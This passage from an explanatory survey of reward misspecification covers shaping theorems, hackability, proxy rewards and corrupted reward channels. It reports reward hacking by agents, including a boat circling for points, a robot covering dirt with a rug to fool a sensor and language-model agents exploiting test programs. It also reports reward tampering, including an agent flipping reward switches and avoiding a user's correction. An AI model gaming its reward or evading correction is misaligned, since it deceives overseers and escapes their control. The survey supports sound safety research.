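and rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Every conservative bonus is potential shaping. A bonus of any other form must pay more on one path than on another from the same state. Now imagine an environment in which the agent has to choose between those two paths, and in which the true reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus. The agent will choose wrongly.

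The converse means only that a bonus of another form will be a mistake in some environment, which may not be the designer's own. For example, the bonus of 0.2 in the corridor doesn't have the required form, but the best policy is still to finish. The bonus of 0.1 for turning right at the fork was also harmless until the door began to jam.

To use this freedom, a designer has to know more about the environment than which moves are possible. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who can rule out certain transitions, such as diagonal jumps on a grid, but doesn't know the probabilities of the rest. Under some conditions on which transitions remain, potential shaping is still the only addition that is safe for all the environments the designer can't rule out. To use another kind of bonus, the designer needs to know something about the actual probabilities or the true reward.

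### Which rewards are equivalent in one environment

If the environment is fixed and known, researchers can say exactly which changes are harmless. For the ranking criterion, Skalse and Abate proved the result in their 2023 paper, assuming finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike if and only if there are a positive number c and a potential Φ such that, for every state s and action a,

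E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = c × E[R₁(s, a, S′)] + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

Here S′ is the next state, which may be random, and E is the average over it. The equation lets the designer multiply the reward by a positive constant and add potential shaping. Because it constrains only averages, it also lets the designer change the rewards for particular outcomes, as long as each action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution.

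Suppose an action leads to a dry floor with probability 0.8 and to a puddle with probability 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward for the dry floor and subtracting 4 from the reward for the puddle changes the average reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the policies keep their order. But if someone mops up the puddle and the action always leads to a dry floor, the agent gets the extra 1 every time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some redistribution of this kind produces exactly those rewards in the new environment without changing any expected reward in the old one.

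The designer can also use the equation to repair a bonus. No choice of c and Φ produces only the 0.1 bonus for entering the right-hand corridor at the fork. But if the designer also subtracts 0.2 from the reward for the next step, from the corridor into the mail room, the two changes together are potential shaping with Φ = 0.2 in the right-hand corridor and 0 elsewhere. Going right then has an observed return of 0.1 + 0.5 × 9.8 = 5, the same as going left.

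Many more changes preserve only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

The designer first chooses a value for each state under the new reward. These values, Ψ, can be any numbers. The designer then sets the rewards so that, for every action that was optimal under the original reward, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value of the current state. For every other action, this sum must be lower, by any amount. The new reward can therefore reverse the order of two terrible policies or rank a mediocre policy below a terrible one.

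The corridor with b = 0.2 meets this condition. Finishing from the last square is worth 1.2. The square behind it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, so stepping back is worth 0.9 × 1.28 ≈ 1.15. Stepping forward is also worth more than stepping back on the other squares. At b = 0.3, stepping back from the last square is worth more than finishing, so the condition fails.

The best-policy criterion is slightly weaker than this, because some policies that are optimal under the true reward need not be optimal under the observed reward. It requires only that in each state at least one action reaches equality, and that every action that does so is optimal under the true reward. The 0.1 bonus at the fork meets this criterion because going right is the only action there that reaches equality.

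### How much can a small error cost?

A reward that someone wrote by hand or learned from data will rarely meet these conditions exactly. How bad can the result be if it misses them by a little?

There is a simple bound. Suppose the observed reward differs from the true reward by at most ε on every step, and γ is below 1. Write J(π) for the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its observed expected return. The errors along any run add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so J(π) and Ĵ(π) can't differ by more than that. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the observed reward. Then

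J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ)

Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*), because π̂ is the best policy under the observed reward

Ĵ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − ε/(1 − γ)

Putting the three lines together, J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return.

An example with two endless loops shows that the bound can't be improved in general. One loop truly earns 2ε more per step than the other, but the observed reward is ε too low on the better loop and ε too high on the worse one. The loops therefore tie on observed reward, and an agent that picks the worse one loses exactly 2ε/(1 − γ).

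Langlois makes this kind of argument in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018) for the average reward per step, where the loss is at most 2ε. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Langlois responds that a slightly wrong reward produces only a slightly worse policy, even if the agent optimises that reward perfectly.

The argument only requires that the observed reward is not much too low along the path of the best policy, π*, and not much too high along the path of the policy the agent ends up with. A reward that is far too low in places the best policy never visits does no damage. If π* is instead a person's way of doing the task and the same two conditions hold, the agent can't end up much worse than the person.

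However, a proxy counts as "slightly wrong" here only if its reward is close to the true reward at every state. Langlois gives the example of a state space that is a line, where the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. If a proxy rewards the point 0.999 instead, the rewarded point has moved by only 0.001, but the error in the reward is 1 at both points, and an agent that optimises the proxy never collects the true reward. A proxy that gives a reward of 0.999 at the point 1 and 0.001 at the point 0.999 is slightly wrong and does very little harm.

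The bound also isn't useful for large, harmless shifts. Adding 100 to every reward in an endless task makes ε equal to 100, yet the best policy doesn't change. It makes more sense to remove potential shaping before measuring the error. If the observed reward is the true reward plus potential shaping plus a remainder of at most ε, the loss is still at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because the shaping doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Jenner and colleagues give a rule for picking one representative from each family of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which lets researchers compare rewards with the shaping removed.

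For rewards learned from data, the main difficulty is that nobody can check the error on every step. Langlois concedes that it is more realistic to assume a small average error over some set of situations. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* finds that assumption much weaker. A low enough average error does guarantee low regret, but a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret. This is usually because training moves the agent towards situations that were rare in the data, where large errors barely affected the average.

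### Treating means as ends

Even a small error in the reward at each step can greatly reduce the true return if the agent can collect it for long enough. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent has to pass through the square before the goal, so the designer adds a reward of 0.02 for each step the agent stays there. With γ = 0.99, moving on to the goal earns 1, while staying forever earns 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. The agent therefore stays, and its true return is 0.

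This doesn't contradict the bound, which allows a loss of 2 × 0.02/0.01 = 4, more than the largest possible loss. Each bonus is only 0.02, but the discounted total is equivalent to 100 of them, or 2, while the goal is worth 1. To be safe in this task, the designer would have to keep the bonus below 0.01 per step, or below 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the paper behind the earlier stepping-stone example, develops this into a theory. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. A reward function should express only the terminal goals. V* reflects both, because a state that leads somewhere good has a high value even if nothing good happens there. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a proxy that mixes the two. Up to scaling and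 a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × V*

where β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states and runs forever. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability p and takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M but sends it straight back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step. The best policy always tries to move, and its average is p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, with an average of −1.

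With M = 20 and p = 0.01, the best average true reward is about 0.19 per step, because the agent spends around 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the terminal goal. V* is about 18.6 higher at the instrumental goal than in the common state, because the reward of 20 is only a step away. A proxy with β = 0.07, which is 93% true reward and 7% value, raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to about 0.37. Under the proxy, staying there earns about 0.37 per step, while the truly optimal policy earns about 0.20. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

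Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, can be unsafe. For any fixed β above 0, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward when M is large enough and p is small enough.

This result and Langlois's are both correct, though they seem to conflict, because they use different measures of a slight error. With β = 0.07, the proxy is wrong by about 1.37 at the instrumental goal. That is small compared with the reward of 20, but about seven times the 0.19 per step that the best policy earns. Langlois's bound allows a loss of up to 2.75 per step, and the actual loss is about 1.19. Langlois's measure is safer for a designer to use, because the agent also compares averages. But designers normally judge an error against the rewards in the specification, which include the 20 but not the 0.19.

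The example depends on an environment where the agent can't visit high-reward states often and can stay in, or keep returning to, a state with high value but low reward. If neither condition holds, a little conflation may do no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work.

Conflation could easily arise without a designer adding any bonus. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people compare the rewards within the clips. But someone who picks a clip in which the agent is about to reach the goal is probably thinking about what comes next. Marklund and colleagues model people who take the future into account this way. Suppose each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and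 the comparisons connect all the states. Then, with unlimited data, the learned reward is V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which it can earn nothing more. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, so the learned reward for it would be high. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the therapist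 might do best by repeatedly asking for one minute of restraint. A real provider would presumably notice and correct this fault, but another instrumental goal might cause the same problem.

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers not to use the reward to tell an agent how to achieve its goal. This is safe, but it gives up the faster learning that made bonuses attractive. A bonus of V*(s′) for being in a state makes being in high-value states a goal in itself. Potential shaping uses the same knowledge but adds γV*(s′) − V*(s), which rewards an increase in value and penalizes a decrease, so the agent gains nothing by lingering.

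Researchers call the result of that addition, averaged over the next state, the optimal advantage. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Knox and colleagues (2024), whose work Marklund and colleagues discuss, point out that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. When they used a learned approximation in a set of tasks that end, the agents did poorly. One likely reason is that the exact advantage is 0 for every step on the best route, so a small positive error on any loop is enough to make repeating the loop more rewarding than finishing.

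## A cleaning robot whose reward undervalues some rooms

A bonus for progress goes wrong when it makes an unintended behaviour the best one. A reward can also mislead an agent that can't follow the best policy, even when that policy is the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

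Suppose a clean attic is truly worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each clean room. Cleaning all three is the best plan under both rewards, with a true return of 5.5 and an observed return of 3. The observed reward therefore meets the best-policy criterion, so a robot that learns the best plan does what the designer wants.

Now suppose the battery is low. The kitchen is large, so the robot has enough charge to clean either the attic and the bedroom or the kitchen alone. Cleaning the two small rooms gives an observed return of 2 and a true return of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen gives an observed return of 1 and a true return of 3. The robot cleans the two small rooms and gets 0.5 less true return than it would from the kitchen, so the observed reward now fails all three criteria.

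The ranking was just as wrong when the battery was full, but the error didn't affect what the robot did. The robot has eight plans, counting cleaning nothing, which make 28 pairs. The observed reward reverses only this pair, although it also ties some plans whose true rewards differ. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the observed reward would reverse no pairs.

### A reward that forgets the kitchen

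The opposite happens when every room is truly worth 1, but the observed reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. No plan has both a higher observed return and a lower true return than another. But a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom gets the maximum observed return of 2, while its true return is 2 out of a possible 3. The observed reward fails the best-policy criterion because the robot can maximize it whether or not it cleans the kitchen.

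The difference between the two examples is what Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger set out to define. Two rewards are a hackable pair, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such policies exist, the two rewards are unhackable, and a switch that raises the expected return under one never lowers it under the other.

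Being unhackable is a slightly weaker requirement than the ranking criterion, because two rewards can be an unhackable pair even if plans that tie under one don't tie under the other. It is also independent of the best-policy criterion. The equal rewards for unequal rooms are hackable, even though they give the right best plan. The reward that omits the kitchen is unhackable, but its best plans include a wrong one as well as right ones.

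It is hard to tell by eye which rooms a designer can safely leave out. If the designer of the second robot had also left out the bedroom, so that only the attic earned a reward, the pair would be hackable, because the attic alone would have a higher observed return than the bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse, Howe and colleagues suggest as an intuition that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single remaining detail. This can fail if, for example, the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the designer leaves out only the kitchen, the least valuable room. The bedroom then has a higher observed return than the attic and kitchen together (1.5 against 1) but a lower true return (1.5 against 1.8). They concede in their appendix that there is no obvious simple rule, and that the designer has to check the sets of rooms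 against each other.

### What happens when the robot can act at random

So far the robot has followed only deterministic plans. If it can also choose rooms at random, the reward that omits the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true return of 1.5 and an observed return of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic has a return of 1 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the observed return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

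This happens for a general reason. If a robot acts at random, its return depends only on a, b and k, the probabilities that it cleans each room. In the example with unequal rooms, the true return is a + 1.5b + 3k and the observed return is a + b + k. Each choice of the three probabilities is a point in a cube, and the eight definite plans are the cube's corners.

For any policy inside the cube, the policies with the same true return lie on a flat plane through its point, and those with the same observed return lie on another. If the two planes cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges. Both returns are higher in one wedge and lower in the wedge opposite. In each of the other two, one return is higher and the other is lower. Because the point has room around it in every direction, the robot can always reach one of these last two wedges by changing its probabilities slightly.

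The planes cross unless they coincide. If they coincide, the two returns rise either in the same direction, so the rewards rank all policies alike, or in opposite directions, so every gain in one is a loss in the other. The only other exception is a trivial reward, which has no plane because it gives every policy the same return.

The same argument works in any environment with finitely many states and actions, because return is always linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return is

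J(π) = the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action there. The rewards are fixed weights, just like the values of the rooms. Longer tasks need one more step in the proof, since averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't average their visit counts. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once and then keeps going left or right visits different places from one that tosses a coin at every step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that slight changes to a policy that takes every action with some probability can nevertheless move its visit counts in every possible direction.

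By their theorem, any two rewards are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution, so practically any other mistake in a reward makes it hackable.

The true and observed rewards can rank policies differently even when all the policies are good. Suppose a robot has a full battery and the rooms have values 1, 1.5 and 3. If it skips the attic 10% of the time and, independently, the bedroom 10% of the time, its true return is 5.25 and its observed return is 2.8. If it skips only the kitchen 10% of the time, its true return is 5.2 and its observed return is 2.9. Both policies are nearly perfect, but the two rewards rank them in opposite orders, for the same reason as when the battery was low. The theorem covers this case and policies that are nearly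 deterministic.

### A corrected theorem for finite sets

If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, the set may contain none in the wedges where the rewards disagree. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is nontrivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it.

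Slowly lowering the kitchen's value from 3, while the other two rooms keep their true values of 1 and 1.5, shows why. At 2.5, the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, while every other pair of plans keeps its order. The new values are not equivalent to the true ones, but the two sets are unhackable. Below 2.5, the tied plans take the opposite of their original order, and the two sets become hackable. The general proof gradually changes the reward into its negative, which would reverse every strict preference, and stops at the first tie.

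The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With two policies they always do, and a reward can only rank one higher, rank the other higher or tie them. A reward that ties them is trivial, so any two nontrivial rewards either agree or rank the policies in opposite order. The same happens with three robots that differ only in whether they clean the kitchen never, half the time or always. The correction excludes few cases of practical interest, and the proof is otherwise unchanged.

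*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves the result about stochastic policies in a new way, by comparing the directions in which a small change of policy raises each return. This version covers agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the environment.

The theorem about finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so a designer who already has a proxy still has to check whether it is unhackable.

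### Is the definition too strict?

If "misspecified" meant "hackable", nearly every reward anyone has written would be misspecified, including many that work well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is "strict, arguably too strict", and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

They think the main problem is that the definition is symmetric. Suppose a dishwashing robot could, by an elaborate series of actions, solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. Its observed reward ranks that below washing the dishes, so the pair is hackable. But the robot was never going to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so the wrong ranking does no harm in practice. It can do harm if the behaviour with a low observed return and a high true return is simple, because the agent may then find it early in training, and the designer may come to trust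 the reward just before further training makes things worse.

Marklund and colleagues object to hackability for much the same reason they object to regret. If we know that a pair is hackable, we can't tell from that alone whether the agent will learn a beneficial or harmful policy.

One remedy is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for world models by counting a disagreement only if the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than a chosen margin. The same approach works for rewards. If the observed reward is wrong by at most ε on every step, the earlier bound rules out any disagreement in which the gap between the policies exceeds ε/(1 − γ) under both rewards. Another remedy, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024, is to call a proxy hackable only if its best policy does worse under the true reward than some reference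 policy does.

The objection seems right if hackability is supposed to identify bad rewards. Hackability is more useful as a warning that almost no proxy is guaranteed to be safe for every possible policy. Any safety therefore has to come from limiting which policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues also conclude.

### More capable agents and worse results

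Limits on an agent often disappear as it improves. A robot that can clean only one room per charge gets an observed return of 1 from any room, so it may happen to choose the kitchen. With a slightly more efficient motor for small rooms, it switches to cleaning the attic and bedroom, which raises its observed return from 1 to 2 but lowers its true return from 3 to 2.5. With a much better battery, it cleans every room and the problem disappears.

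In 2022, Pan and colleagues looked for this effect in the simulations where larger networks stopped cars from merging. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The table lists their nine proxies.

| Setting | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Did true reward drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
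| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Atari | Penalises shooting | No |
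| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

One of the four proxies that merely gave something the wrong weight did harm here, compared with three of the four that Pan and colleagues classed as measuring the wrong thing. But the experimenters chose the nine cases themselves, and nine is too few to support a general rule.

The count of five harmful proxies also depends on what "more capable" means. Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists such a proxy as harmless. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections had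 a similar but slight effect in the pandemic simulation.

Some of the harmful policies also had benefits. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, and the true reward penalized that as politically damaging. In the Atari game, by contrast, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

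A bad proxy can still correlate strongly with the true reward, so a designer who checks the correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per agent, once early in training and once at the agent's highest proxy reward. It was lower in the trained agents but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation.

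### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer who sees an agent misbehave usually edits the reward by hand and trains again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, released in October 2025, automates this. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill call a reward misspecified if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the best policy. This definition is essentially the best-policy criterion.

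The method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains an agent on the current reward and records runs by this agent and by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person then compares pairs of these runs and picks the better one in each. A neural network learns a correction that makes the reward match these judgments.

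Many corrections would fit the same judgments, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It is designed to leave the rewards alone where the proxy already matched the person's judgment, and to lower the reward of the worse run, rather than raise that of the better one, where the proxy was wrong. The reasoning is that reward hacking usually comes from a reward that is too high somewhere.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations, and on a grid where a robot has to water tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the insulin task, they roughly swapped the two rewards used by Pan and colleagues, who had taken the cost to a poor patient as the true reward and found that an agent trained to reduce health risk gave more insulin than was economical. Hatgis-Kessell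 and colleagues took health risk as the true reward, and the agent trained to save money sacrificed the patient's health. Hackability is symmetric, so either both versions would count as hackable or neither would, but few people would think the two mistakes equally bad.

The judgments came from a simulated person who usually, but not always, preferred the run with the higher true return. Each round used 361 comparisons in the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. These comparisons required far fewer runs, because the method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. For example, the 6,241 comparisons came from 79 runs of each policy.

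They compared the method with four others that learn from comparisons. Two of these also correct the proxy, and the other two learn a reward from scratch. Over nine repetitions, the method did significantly better than all four in at least one round of every task except traffic. None of the four did significantly better than it in any task once the comparisons had begun. It also outperformed the reference policy in every task, and using a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well.

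One failure in the tomato grid resembles the confusion of means and ends. A method that learned from scratch was given 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the better run entered more tomato squares. The method learned to reward every entry, although watering a tomato counts only once. As a result, the robot stayed on a single tomato square.

The repair has limits. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell when the experimenters trained an agent on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair. In the grid, the method couldn't fix a proxy reward that was a random neural network. No real people took part in the experiments, and the method did worse in the grid when the simulated person was much less reliable.

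Under strong assumptions, including error-free judgments on every pair of runs, the learned policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The repaired reward and the true one are therefore unhackable, but only relative to the set of those two policies. The guarantee avoids the impossibility theorem because it covers so few policies.

### Hiding dirt from a sensor

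In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) repairs a reward without any comparisons. A cleaning robot moves for 40 steps on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. The true reward counts deliveries. The observed reward is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24.

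A hand-written policy that covered all the dirt with the rug scored 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. Another that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. Their final sensor readings are nearly the same, but discounting favours covering the dirt because it doesn't require trips to the bin.

Osei then trained two agents, neither of which received the true reward. One received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and also if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

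| Agent | Sensor score | Deliveries | Times it covered dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor reward with penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty works because of an exact identity. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so over a whole run

rise in sensor score = deliveries + tricks

where a trick is either covering dirt or keeping hold of it to the end. If we ignore discounting and the potential shaping that Osei added, the penalised agent's total reward is the rise in sensor score minus twice the number of tricks. By the identity, this equals deliveries minus tricks, so a delivery is worth 1 and a trick costs 1.

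The reported results are not entirely consistent. Osei describes the penalised agent as free of both tricks, but reports a total of one trick and no covering, which means the agent finished the run holding dirt. Discounting may partly explain this. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 30 steps away is worth only about 0.43 when the agent picks up the dirt, while picking it up earns 1 immediately. The other agent's figures don't quite agree either. Its sensor score of 23 implies that three pieces of dirt had disappeared, but the reported total is two.

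The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without a penalty. All the training used one fixed layout.

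More generally, the penalty requires the designer to know every trick in advance and be able to detect it. By the identity, a designer who can count the tricks can subtract that count from the rise in the sensor score to get the number of deliveries, which is the true return. Instead of a list of tricks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method needs someone who can look at two runs and tell which is better.

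## A racing boat and a faulty reward sensor

The sensor in Osei's cleaning grid accurately counted the squares that didn't look dirty, but that was the wrong thing to count. A sensor can also count the right thing inaccurately, and an agent may respond to both faults in the same way.

The best-known example of a reward that measures the wrong thing comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

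The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it came back just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a badly designed shaping reward. The agent can collect them again and again, like the bonus for each step forward in the corridor. But the points were the game's own score, not a reward OpenAI added to speed up learning.

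*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares the boat with an imaginary house robot, which discovers that standing in the shower gives it the maximum reward by short-circuiting its reward sensor or making its software overflow. The robot stands in the shower even if its designer chose exactly the right reward for housework.

### One model for both faults

The paper describes both cases with a corrupt reward MDP. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ that turns the true reward into the observed one:

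observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

Cₛ turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. In the boat race, it raises the reward in the lagoon, where the true reward is 0.

According to a footnote, the true reward and the observed reward are enough to define the model, without a corruption function. Each state has only one true reward, so the model doesn't need the other values of Cₛ, which give the readings the sensor would have produced if the true reward had been different. For example, a sensor that turns everything into 1 differs from one that swaps 0 and 1, but if standing in the shower is truly worth 0, both give a reading of 1. A working sensor would give the same reading if the designer had mistakenly decided to reward showering. The model therefore includes the size of the gap between true and observed reward in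 each state, but not its cause.

The ranking, best-policy and result criteria also compare only the true and observed rewards, so they apply to the boat and the robot in the same way, and both observed rewards fail all three.

### Four causes

The cause matters to whoever has to fix the problem.

| Cause of the gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong reward | Points for targets in a boat race | Change the reward, or learn it from people |
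| A sensor or program misreads the right reward | The shower | Repair it, or check its readings against other evidence |
| The agent interferes with the reward process | An agent rewrites the program that computes its reward | Remove the incentive to interfere |
| An attacker alters the signal | Someone hijacks the channel that carries a supervisor's scores | Secure the channel |

For the boat, OpenAI suggests having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could also rate the agent's runs, and a very small number of ratings might have been enough. A third suggestion is to train the agent on many similar games so that it can infer what racing games usually reward. The agent could then carry a mistake from one setting to another, for example by learning from racing games that leaving the road brings a small penalty and applying that where the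 penalty is large. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes making the reward function itself an agent that searches for situations the learner rates high and a person rates low.

A better description of housework wouldn't help the shower robot, because any reward would pass through the same short circuit.

Interference by the agent is harder to prevent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. As an example of the first, it describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. An agent tampers with the input if it tapes a picture of a diamond to the camera that counts diamonds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026)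 recounts how researchers have since documented tool-using language model agents exploiting reward signals and test programs.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now, rather than the one it will have later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can step on two switches, which reverse the signs of the two rewards. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

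An agent that judges its plans by the current reward function has no reason to use the switches, but it may still avoid the user. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it stays away and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will keep determining its actions, it has no reason to stay away. The user then corrects the program, and the agent collects diamonds.

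Everitt and colleagues also mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they don't expect this to stop increasingly capable agents. These defences are more natural against an outside attacker, because changing the agent's incentives doesn't change the attacker's.

### Does a broken sensor make an objective misspecified?

Researchers disagree about whether all four causes should be called misspecification. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* labels the boat race "reward misspecification", the shower "sensory error", and an agent taking over its own reward channel "wireheading". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward function would in principle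 fix reward gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the function.

Other researchers use the word more broadly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it doesn't match the designer's actual preferences, whatever the reason. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) count wireheading and sensor malfunction as kinds of misspecification.

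Krakovna and colleagues argue for the broad use. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. In their view, the underlying problem was not the bug but the task specification, which rested on false assumptions about the simulator's physics. By the same reasoning, the shower robot's task was misspecified because its designer wrongly assumed that the sensor would stay dry.

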